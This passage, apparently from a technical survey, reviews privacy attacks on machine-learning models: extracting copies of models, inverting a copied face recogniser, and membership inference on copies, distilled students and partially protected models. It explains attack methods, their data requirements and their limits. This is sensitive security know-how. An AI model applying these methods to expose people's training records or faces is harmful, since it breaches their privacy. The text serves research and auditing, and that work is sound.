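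For example, suppose a target labels a certain query "bird" 80% of the time if a particular record was in its training set, and 40% of the time if it wasn't. An attacker who flags the record whenever the answer is "bird" is right 70% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Suppose a copy gives the same answer as the target 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. If the attacker queries the copy instead, the true positive rate falls from 80% to 74%, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 42%, and the attacker is right 66% of the time.

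In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) apply the theorem to distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher". They point out that learned extraction closely resembles distillation, with the target as the teacher and the copy as the student. An attack on the student can't be stronger than the best attack on the teacher.

The inequality compares the copy with the answers used to build it. An attacker who also sends the candidate record to the target gets one more answer, often the most informative one. Attacking the target directly should therefore usually work better, if the attacker can do it.

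However, the inequality doesn't limit how much easier the information is to extract from a copy. An attacker can calculate gradients on the copy instead of estimating them through queries, and can try any number of attacks without paying for queries or being noticed. They also don't have to send candidate records to the target's owner, who might otherwise see which people the attacker is interested in.

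### When the answers determine the weights

The limit offers no protection if the attacker can calculate the target's weights from its answers. Three scores were enough to recover the two weights and the bias of the small logistic regression in the previous section. In such cases, the answers contain as much information about the training set as the weights do, and the copy has the same weights as the target, so every white-box attack works equally well on it. For a ReLU network, the recovered weights may differ from the originals in the order and scale of the neurons, but this matters little for most attacks.

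The same applies if a company trains only the last layer of a public model on its own data and an attacker solves for that layer. The copy then contains every weight that the private data influenced.

Tramèr and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the model contains its training records. Kernel logistic regression stores some of those records, x₁ to xₛ, and scores a new input by its similarity to each:

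score for class i = Σᵣ αᵢᵣ K(x, xᵣ) + βᵢ

K measures similarity, and α and β are fitted numbers. An attacker who solves for all the unknowns also recovers the stored records. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model with 20 stored pictures of handwritten digits. Starting from random guesses, they solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, which took about 5,000 queries because each query gives ten equations. The recovered pictures closely resembled individual training digits.

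That attacker knew how many pictures the model stored. In a second test, the model stored all 1,257 of its training pictures, but the attacker's copy had room for only ten, and these looked like averages of the training digits in each class. No commercial service offered this type of model at the time, so the result mainly shows how much an exact copy can reveal.

### Inverting a copied face recogniser

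Tramèr and colleagues also ran the best-known white-box privacy attack on a copy. They extracted one of the face recognisers that Fredrikson and colleagues had attacked with model inversion, then inverted the copy.

The model was a softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to many classes. It gave a probability for each of 40 people. To reconstruct the face of person i, the attacker repeatedly changes an image to raise that person's probability, pᵢ. The gradient gives the direction of the change:

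∇ₓ log pᵢ = wᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ

Here wⱼ is the list of weights for person j, with one weight per pixel. Each step makes the image match person i's weights more closely and the weights of the people it currently resembles less closely.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate this direction for all 10,304 pixels at once. Without the weights, the attacker can estimate the direction by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about 10,304 queries per step. The direct black-box attack needed about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40 people.

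Tramèr and colleagues sent 41,216 queries to the model, fitted a copy to the probabilities it returned, and ran all 40 inversions on the copy. The reconstructed faces were visually indistinguishable from those they got by inverting the real model with its own weights. The attack used about 20 times fewer queries than direct inversion and took about 11 hours instead of 16. The saving comes from reusing the copy for all 40 faces. For a single face, direct inversion would have needed only half as many queries as building the copy.

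The copy's probabilities differed from the target's by only about 0.001 on average. This unusual accuracy was possible because the target model had a single layer. The logarithm of the ratio between two of its probabilities is a linear function of the pixels, so 10,305 suitable queries are enough in principle to determine everything about the weights that affects the answers. Each answer contained 40 probabilities, but Tramèr and colleagues count each query as one equation when they describe their equations as too few to determine the weights. The demonstration is therefore closer to exact extraction than to learning an approximate copy.

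Like Fredrikson and colleagues' original attack, this one recovers a typical image for each class, not a training photograph. The image shows a particular person only because each class is one person. Attacking a model trained on different photographs of the same 40 people would probably produce similar faces. Revealing someone's appearance can still be a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't show which photographs were in the training set.

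This also explains why inversion works so well on a copy. Inversion depends on how the model responds to inputs, which is what extraction copies, whereas membership inference depends on small traces of individual records.

Deep networks are harder to invert. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that searching over pixels in a deep model tends to produce meaningless patterns that the model still scores highly. Later attacks avoid this by searching only among images that a generative model can produce, often one trained on public images of faces. Some detail in the result may then come from those public images, and an attack on an approximate copy adds the copy's errors.

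### Testing membership on a copy

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, tested whether traces of individual training records survive copying. Their "transfer attack" needs only labels from the target:

1. The attacker collects pictures similar to the target's training data and asks the target to label them.
2. They train a copy on these labels.
3. They calculate the copy's loss on each candidate, using the candidate's true label, and flag those with a low loss as members.

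The copy was trained on neither the members nor the non-members in the test, so any difference it shows between the two groups must have come through the target's labels.

The attack did best on a target trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUC of 0.94. The baseline, which flags every candidate that the target labels correctly, reached 0.815. But this target had trained on only 100 pictures, while the attacker used 46,000 to build the copy. If the target classified all its training pictures correctly, the baseline's AUC implies that it classified only about 37% of new ones correctly. Each training picture would have had a large influence on such a model.

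Li and Zhang also report results for targets with more training data and compare the transfer attack with two attacks that query the target about each candidate. One uses the target's confidence scores. The other, the boundary attack, measures how much the attacker must alter a candidate before the target's predicted label changes.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | AUC, CIFAR-10 model with 1,500 training pictures | AUC, face model with 250 training pictures |
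|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the target's label is correct | 0.705 | 0.665 |
| Transfer | The copy's loss | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Score-based | The target's confidence scores | 0.866 | 0.755 |
| Boundary | The target's labels for altered candidates | 0.875 | 0.862 |

The direct attacks were clearly better, as expected from the data processing inequality. On the face model, the copy added almost nothing to the baseline, perhaps because the attacker had only 1,417 pictures to build it from.

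The transfer attack can still save queries when there are many candidates. The boundary attack used up to 15,000 queries per candidate, although its results stopped improving after about 2,500. Even at 2,500 queries each, testing 19 candidates takes more queries than labelling 46,000 pictures once. The transfer attack also works against defences that alter confidence scores. One such defence, MemGuard, cut the score-based attack's AUC on the CIFAR-10 model from 0.866 to 0.515 but had no effect on the transfer attack.

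The transfer attack uses only the copy's output, so it doesn't test whether the copy's gradients or hidden values reveal anything more about the target's training data.

### How answers about other pictures reveal a record

Jagielski and colleagues ran a more demanding test with LiRA, which compares a model's confidence with that of shadow models. Their CIFAR-10 teacher models trained on pictures from a pool of 30,000. The researchers removed near-duplicates from the dataset, then trained the student models on the teacher's probabilities for 14,725 other pictures.

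The attacker trains shadow teachers with and without each candidate, distils each teacher into a shadow student, and compares the real student's confidence on the candidate with that of the two groups of shadow students. The attacker must know which pictures the real student learned from. Someone who has extracted a model knows this because they chose the queries.

Average attack accuracy fell after distillation, but the paper reports that the attack worked nearly as well on the student as on the teacher for a large fraction of records. The numbers it gives cover only 5% of the records, for which attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on the shopping records of Purchase-100, and 4 on the hospital records of Texas-100. Some of these records may have been hard to identify even in the teacher, which would leave little room for accuracy to fall. The paper's plots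 are better evidence because they also show records that were easy to identify both before and after distillation.

To find out how the information reached the students, the researchers attacked the teacher's answers without querying any model about the candidate. One candidate was a picture of a red parrot, labelled "bird". Teachers that had trained on it gave slightly different "bird" scores to other pictures with similar red colours than teachers that had not. Only two of the ten most informative pictures showed birds. Using only the answers to these ten, the attack correctly identified whether a teacher had trained on the parrot picture 73% of the time.

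Each answer is only weak evidence. Suppose the "bird" score of a red car averages −4.0 across models that didn't train on the parrot and −3.5 across models that did, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A score of −3.5 is then only 1.13 times as likely from a model that trained on the parrot as from one that didn't. Ten independent answers like this would together be about 3.5 times as likely.

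The parrot was one of the more exposed records. Across CIFAR-10, this indirect attack identified only about 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It did no better than guessing unless the researchers looked at the score for the candidate's label and kept only the most informative answers. It also used 4,000 shadow models.

The attack on the student worked better than the attack on the answers the student learned from. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, under which no attack on the student can beat the best possible attack on the answers, because the researchers' attack on the answers wasn't the best possible one. Training a student seems to combine weak evidence from thousands of answers into a single prediction about the candidate. Building a copy can therefore help an attacker use information they already have but can't easily extract.

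### Evidence that copies leak less

In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) copied image classifiers to build a defence against inputs designed to fool them. A membership inference attack was right about 57% of the time on a target and about 52% on its copy. The copies were still very accurate, with one classifying 92.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 93.0% for its target. A copy can therefore reproduce nearly all of a model's accuracy while losing most of what a simple membership attack can detect.

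When the researchers built the copy from other data, the attack's success fell below 51%. However, those copies also included the defence, which adds random noise to inputs and lowered the attack's success on its own, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from the change of data. The researchers report only average success, so a few records could still be highly exposed. The attack was also weak to begin with, and a stronger one might have found more in the copies.

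Karmakar and Basu's results seem to show the opposite. They ran the same membership attack on their targets and on the copies they had made with Marich:

| Target | Members | Non-members | Attack accuracy on the target | Attack accuracy on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.0% | 96.3% |
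| Simple image network | Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | Handwritten letters | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| BERT | BBC news articles | Articles from another news collection | 98.6% | 94.4% |

They conclude that the copies are informative replicas of their targets. But the members and non-members came from different datasets, so an attack could score well by telling digits from letters or photographs, without detecting membership. A logistic regression model is too simple to memorise tens of thousands of digits. Suri and colleagues' attacks on a similar model did little better than guessing when the non-members were also digits.

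In four of the five tests, the copy had trained on some of the letters, photographs or articles from the collection that supplied the non-members. An attack that detected the copy's own training data would have tended to flag those items as members. The high accuracies therefore probably show that the copies, like their targets, respond differently to different kinds of input, so they are not good evidence that the copies reveal private records.

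### Copies that contain some of the original weights

An attacker can sometimes get part of a model's weights directly. Companies that run models on customers' devices can hide the weights in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the device's owner can't read. Running a whole model there can be 50 times slower, so several schemes hide only the parts that seem most sensitive and leave the rest on an ordinary graphics processor.

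In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked five such schemes in three stages. The attacker first takes a public model with the same architecture and replaces its weights with whichever original weights are exposed. They then query the protected model and train this partial copy on the labels it returns. Finally, they run a membership attack on the copy's confidence scores. The table shows results for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100. The copies' accuracy figures come from a separate test of the same schemes.

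| What the hardware protects | Membership attack accuracy | Copy's accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| The last layer | 81.1% | 70.1% |
| The first four layers | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| A random fifth of the layers | 76.3% | 79.3% |
| The largest 1% of weights | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| The whole model | 50.0% | 15.4% |

When the owner protected only part of the model, the attack often worked almost as well as with no protection. The data processing inequality for answers doesn't limit this attacker, because most of the copy's weights are the target's own, learned directly from the private data.

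The last row doesn't show that copies built from labels alone are safe, because the copy in that test had learned too little about the target to carry much information. The attacker could send fewer than 1% as many queries as there were training records, and the copy classified only 15.4% of new pictures correctly. The attack's accuracy in this setting was 50.00% in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that it gave every record the same verdict. Li and Zhang's transfer attack, which used tens of thousands of queries, did detect membership from labels.

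In the defence the paper proposes, the owner keeps a public model unchanged, trains small additional pieces on the private data, and puts all of them in the protected hardware. The exposed weights then contain no information about the private data, and the attack's accuracy falls to 50%. On average, about 3.4% of the model's computation has to run in the protected hardware.

### Distilled language models

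There is less evidence about language models. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) found that membership attacks were about equally accurate overall on teachers and students, but that students protected members less well than teachers did and non-members better. Copying therefore doesn't always reduce the risk to the people in the training data. But companies that distil their own models to make them smaller often use the same data for teacher and student. Attacks on a student that trained on a text itself provide little evidence of what would pass to a copier who never had that text.

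A copy can also reveal data that was never in the target's training set. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher may receive extra records to help it guide the student, and an attacker could infer from the student which records the teacher had received. This shows that information about specific records can pass through a language model's predictions, but not that information about the teacher's original training data does.

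### Which records remain exposed

Models are most at risk when an attacker can calculate their weights from their answers. Examples are logistic regressions and privately trained last layers on top of public models. Every training record is then as exposed as it would be if the owner had published the weights. For a face recogniser with one class per person, even a good approximate copy may reveal what each person looks like, whether or not it reveals anything about particular photographs.

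For other models, the records most at risk are those that noticeably change the target's answers to the attacker's queries. These are more likely to be unusual, or to come from a small training set that the model has largely memorised. Jagielski and colleagues found that the records easiest to identify in the teacher also tended to be the easiest to identify in the student, but the relationship was loose. Distillation protected some records much better than others that had been equally exposed in the teacher. So even though copies leak less on average, an owner can't assume that a particular record is safe.

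How much a copy leaks also depends on the form of the answers used to train it. Jagielski and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that makes the teacher's probabilities more even when it is high and closer to all-or-nothing when it is low. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% by a factor of about four. Copies built from labels alone may therefore leak less than copies built from full probabilities, but Li and Zhang's results show that they can still leak. Attackers who can insert mislabelled records into the target's training set can increase the risk, because those records make others easier to identify in both the target and its answers.

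Differential privacy protects against attacks on copies as well as attacks on the target. The attacker builds the copy from the target's answers, which depend on the target's weights, so the earlier bound on membership inference applies to any attack on the copy, however closely the copy matches the target.

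## What the attacker must know about the data

An attacker who has a model's weights, or a good copy of them, usually still needs data to compare with the target's training data. The attacker can't interpret a loss of 0.2 on a patient's record without knowing what loss to expect from a model that never trained on that patient. Papers often assume that the attacker "knows the data distribution", meaning the population and collection process that the training records came from. That phrase can refer to very different amounts of knowledge.

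### Five kinds of knowledge

| What the attacker has | What it allows | Who could plausibly have it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the task | Sending sensible queries and collecting public data of the right kind | Anyone who can use the service |
| Unlabelled samples from a similar source | Building a copy from the target's answers, or teaching a reconstruction attack what the data usually looks like | A competitor, or anyone who can gather public photographs or text |
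| Labelled samples from the same distribution | Training shadow models and setting a threshold for membership | Someone with access to the same source, such as another buyer of a commercial dataset |
| Some confirmed members | Training an attack directly on the target model | A federated participant, or someone who has obtained part of the dataset |
| Every training record except the one in question | The Inverse Hessian Attack | The owner, or an auditor working with the owner |

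A federated participant has labelled data for the right task, because it couldn't train otherwise. It also has confirmed members, since its own records helped to train the global model, and it can hold back other records as confirmed non-members. But its data may not resemble the other participants'. For example, a children's hospital and a clinic for the elderly could both help to train a model that predicts readmissions. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) points out that even organisations serving the same people can hold very different data if each collects a biased sample. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem in their federated experiments by giving every participant a random sample of the same dataset.

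### How the data enters an attack

Model extraction requires the least knowledge of the data. The target model labels the attacker's queries, and the queries don't have to look much like the training data. Karmakar and Basu copied a classifier of handwritten digits more accurately by querying it with photographs than with handwritten letters.

Membership inference usually requires much more knowledge, because the attacker has to estimate how a model would behave with and without the candidate record in its training data. According to *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), LiRA, the standard shadow-model attack, does this using information about the data distribution, the training algorithm and the architecture.

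The usual tests of LiRA give the attacker even more than that. Every model, including the target, trains on a random half of the same dataset. The attacker's data therefore contains the target's entire training set, and the only thing the attacker doesn't know is which half that was.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA with and without access to the target's data pool. When the attacker's shadow models used the same pool of CIFAR-100 pictures as the target, including the candidates, LiRA identified 18.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the attacker had only separate pictures from the same dataset, it identified 2.7%. Part of this fall comes from losing the "in" models, the shadow models that trained on the candidate. Jebreel and Sánchez removed only those models and kept the shared pool, which cut the rate from 15.8% to 6.0%.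 The fall in the first experiment may be larger because of the separate data, although the two experiments also used different networks.

Data from a different source can mislead the attacker badly. Suppose a hospital with many elderly patients trains the target model, and the model gives an 80-year-old's record a log-odds of 5. Models trained on that hospital's data would average 5 without this record, because they learn from many similar patients, and 6 with it. The attacker, however, trains shadow models on data from a hospital with few elderly patients, and these average 2 without the record and 6 with it. If the log-odds in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the attacker calculates that a log-odds of 5 is 55 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. With data from the right hospital, the ratio would be about 0.6, which is slight evidence against membership.

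Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier findings that even mild mismatches can raise the false positive rate, and that thresholds set on shadow models transfer poorly to other datasets and architectures. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) cites similar results and adds that mismatches are common when companies fine-tune language models on private data. Neither paper measures the effect itself.

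### Learning with and without known members

Nasr and colleagues tested their white-box attack under three assumptions about what the attacker knows about the data. In one, the supervised version, the attack network learns from known members and non-members of the target's training set. In another, the shadow version, the attacker trains the same kind of network on a shadow model and then applies it to the target.

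In the unsupervised version, the attacker has a collection of records that includes some members but doesn't know which they are. The attack works in three steps:

1. A network compresses all the measurements for a record into a single number.
2. A second network tries to work out from that number the record's loss, the length of its gradient, and the model's confidence and uncertainty. Training the two networks together forces the number to retain this information.
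3. A clustering algorithm splits the records into two groups by that number, and the attacker labels the group with the smaller gradients as members.

| Target | Supervised | Unsupervised | Shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-100) | 74.3% | 71.2% | 64.2% |
| ResNet (CIFAR-100) | 64.3% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Texas-100 | 68.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
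| Purchase-100 | 73.4% | 71.0% | 68.2% |

Knowing which records were members improved accuracy by at most 3.1 points over the unsupervised attack, but by 3.0 to 10.1 points over the shadow version, possibly because the attack network learns patterns in the gradients of one set of weights. A neuron in the shadow model may have a different function from the neuron in the same position in the target, so those patterns may not hold in the target.

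The comparison has weaknesses. The shadow version used only one shadow model per target. For CIFAR-100, that model shared at least 40,000 of its 50,000 training images with the target, because the dataset has only 60,000. The unsupervised attack may depend on many of the candidates being members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, an algorithm that looks for two groups might split the records by something other than membership, such as how difficult they are.

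Reducing the number of known members had little effect within the range tested. Against AlexNet, the supervised attack was 75.1% accurate with 25,000 known members and 73.2% with 10,000, although the smaller test also used fewer known non-members. But 10,000 is a fifth of the training set, far more than most outsiders could confirm.

*Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Yang, 2022) compared attackers who had part of the real training set with attackers who had other data from the same distribution. Across 12 image classifiers, having real training records did not significantly improve the attacks. Data from the same distribution may therefore be a good substitute for known training records, at least when attacks are measured by average accuracy, which can hide differences at low false positive rates.

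### Knowing all the other records

The Inverse Hessian Attack depends much more on complete knowledge of the training data. Suri and colleagues ran it on the reduced Purchase-100 dataset and withheld a random share of the other training records from the attacker.

| Share of the other records known | AUC | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.1% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.2% |
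| 80% | 0.692 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 0.638 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.1% |

When a tenth of the records were missing, the attack identified less than a quarter as many members at this false positive rate. With only a fifth of the records, it did no better than guessing at that rate.

The attack is fragile because it adds up many gradients that nearly cancel. Suppose a model has one weight, the candidate's gradient is 2, and the gradients of three other training records are 5, −3 and −4. Those three add up to −2, which cancels the candidate's gradient and suggests that the candidate was in the training set. An attacker who doesn't have the last record gets +2 instead, which has the same sign as the candidate's gradient and suggests that the candidate was not.

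### How much a prior supplies

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker's knowledge of the data acts as a prior, which favors some guesses over others before the attacker looks at the gradient. An attacker who knows only that the data consists of photographs can favor smooth pictures. A generative model trained on similar data is a much stronger prior, because it restricts the search to realistic pictures.

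When such an attack succeeds, it can be hard to tell how much came from the gradient and how much from the prior. Valadi and colleagues separated the two by starting their gradient-matching search from a mixture of noise and the true picture:

starting picture = (1 − α) × noise + α × true picture

The attacker starts from a mix of the true picture and noise, where α is the weight on the true picture. The starting point therefore ranges from pure noise, which gives no information about the picture, at α = 0 to the picture itself at α = 1. If a pixel is 0.8 in the true picture and 0.2 in the noise, its starting value is 0.5 when α = 0.5.

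On small CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack on Swin-T and SwinV2-T rebuilt the target accurately from every starting picture, so the gradient must have supplied most of the information. On ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the results steadily worsened as the starting picture became noisier. For MaxViT-T, a measure of visible difference from the true picture rose from 0.014 to 0.131. The results looked cleaner than their starting pictures, but Valadi and colleagues attribute much of this to the preference for smooth pictures, which removes noise even if the gradient contributes nothing.

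They conclude that the information in the gradient limits how much a prior can help. They treat the test as an upper bound because no real attacker would start with a partial copy of the target picture. However, the test measures only the value of a good starting point. A learned prior like GradViT's can guide every step of the search, which may help in ways that a starting point doesn't.

### When members are rare

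Poor knowledge of the data does the most damage when few of the candidates are members. Let π be the share of candidates who are members. The precision of an attack, which is the share of its flags that are correct, is

precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training set. An attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 5 members and about 10 non-members, so about one flag in three is correct. If the false positive rate rises to 1% because the attacker's data doesn't match the target's, the attack flags 5 members and 99 non-members, and only about one flag in twenty is correct.

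The attacker may not notice, because measuring the false positive rate on the target requires records that they know the owner didn't use. Records created after training ended would qualify, but they may differ from older records in other ways.

Jebreel and Sánchez found that the false positive rate can differ from the intended one even when the shadow data comes from the same pool as the target model's training data. On their CIFAR-10 models trained to reduce overfitting, thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 0.001% gave an average of 0.033%. The standard deviation was 0.466%, so the rate must have been far above the average for a few models and below it for most.

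When 10% of the candidates were members, LiRA's precision averaged 91% against these models, but 71% if the owners had started from a pretrained network. Precision stayed high on heavily overfitted models. These averages help little if an attacker has a single target, because the attacker can't tell whether the target is one of the models on which the threshold fails.

### Attacks that claim to need less

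Recent attacks have reduced the number of queries and the amount of computation more than the need for matching data.

Du and colleagues' attack replaces LiRA's 256 shadow models with 10 models that imitate the target. The attacker first trains each one to give the same answers as the target on the attacker's own data, which shows how the target treats records it hasn't trained on. Training then continues on a small set of the attacker's records, which shows how the model's confidence changes once it has trained on a record. For each candidate, the attack calculates

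score = (target's confidence − "out" average)² − (target's confidence − "in" average)².

With a confidence score of 5, an "out" average of 2 and an "in" average of 6, the result is (5 − 2)² − (5 − 6)² = 9 − 1 = 8. A positive result means that the target behaves more like a model that trained on the record than one that did not.

On CIFAR-10, the attack identified 3.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.9% for LiRA, and took about 7 hours instead of 142. The attacker's images were separate from the target's, but both sets came from CIFAR-10.

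The attack in *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) needs only one query per candidate. The attacker sees only the predicted label and doesn't need to know the target's architecture. They train several models of their own and use them to alter the candidate just enough that a model not trained on it should misclassify it. If the target still gives the right label, the attacker flags the candidate as a member.

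On CIFAR-10, OSLO's best precision was 96.2% among settings that caught more than 1% of members, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier label-only attack. If the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, as is usual, OSLO's precision would fall to about 20% when only 1% of candidates are members. OSLO also needs data from the same distribution as the target model's training data, and in the experiments the attacker had as many training pictures as the target's owner.

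Suri, Kanani and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the attacker has the exact candidate record. An attacker who wants to know whether a person's photographs were in a training set is more likely to have other photographs of that person than the exact ones. In their attack, the attacker measures the model's loss on these other samples and infers that the person's data was in the training set if enough of the losses are low. A second version tracks the losses across rounds of federated learning.

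To choose the threshold, the attacker still needs to know whether a few other people's data was used. With as few as five such people, the attacks reached F1 scores of up to 0.8 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The F1 score combines precision with the share of members found, and a perfect score is 1. If half the candidates were members, flagging everyone would score 0.67. The attacks worked less well on lines from Shakespeare's plays, where different people's data looked almost the same. The approach therefore suits data in which individuals are recognisable, such as faces or handwriting.

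### Detecting the source instead of membership

An attack can score well without detecting membership if the members and non-members in the test come from different sources. The tests on Karmakar and Basu's copied models had this flaw.

The problem is especially serious for language models, because researchers rarely know which texts a company used. A common solution, used by WikiMIA, is to split texts by whether they date from before or after the model's training cutoff. This makes the labels reliable, but the two groups then also differ in content.

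Suppose 60% of the newer passages mention a year or an event from after that date, and none of the older ones do. A rule that labels every passage without such a mention as a member identifies all the members but mislabels 40% of the non-members. If half the passages are members, the rule is right 80% of the time without using the model. A classifier that also learns other differences in vocabulary and topic could do better.

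An AUC of 0.8 on such a benchmark may therefore reflect no leakage from the model. The same applies to the AUCs near 1 that some white-box attacks achieved on WikiMIA. A fair evaluation would compare the attack with a classifier given only the text, and count only the improvement over that classifier as evidence of leakage. It is better to draw members and non-members from the same collection, as the MIMIR benchmark does, but this requires a model whose training data is public.

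Real attackers face the same difficulty. An attacker who sets a threshold using recent articles as known non-members may flag every older article as training data, whether or not the model trained on it.

### Realistic attackers and worst-case audits

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They reviewed 13 black-box attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. To count as effective, an attack had to succeed against a model that was accurate and not overfitted, have a precision of at least 95% when 10% of candidates were members, and require a reasonable amount of computation. No attack met all these conditions. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used overfitted models.

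They also describe a paradox. If the training set covers only part of a population, an attacker who knows only some facts about a person can't be certain of having found that person's record, because someone else may share those facts. But if it covers everyone, the person's membership is already known.

The criticism of the experiments is convincing, and it applies to much white-box research too, since Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers thousands of known members. But some of the conditions are too strict. The paradox concerns attackers who want to infer an unknown attribute with certainty. It doesn't apply when membership itself is sensitive, as in a dataset of cancer patients, and the review accepts this. An attacker looking for people to investigate further may also not need 95% precision.

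The review also rates any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding. This is reasonable for large models but not for small ones. In Du and colleagues' tests, LiRA took about three hours on one graphics processor to attack a model trained on Texas hospital records.

The main reply to such criticism is that auditors should assume the strongest attacker, because a model's owner can't know what data other people have and can't take back published weights if a related dataset leaks later. Suri and colleagues argue that auditors can use their extra access to better estimate what an attacker without it could do. Differential privacy is based on the same cautious assumption. The drawback is that owners may add more noise than the real risk justifies. The review warns that in healthcare even a 1% fall in performance can have serious consequences, particularly for diagnosing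 rare diseases.

Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. If a strong attack fails even when the attacker has nearly all the training records, the owner has good but not conclusive evidence that weaker attackers would fail too. If the attack succeeds, the auditor still has to check whether it would work with the data that a competitor, a federated participant or a stranger could get.
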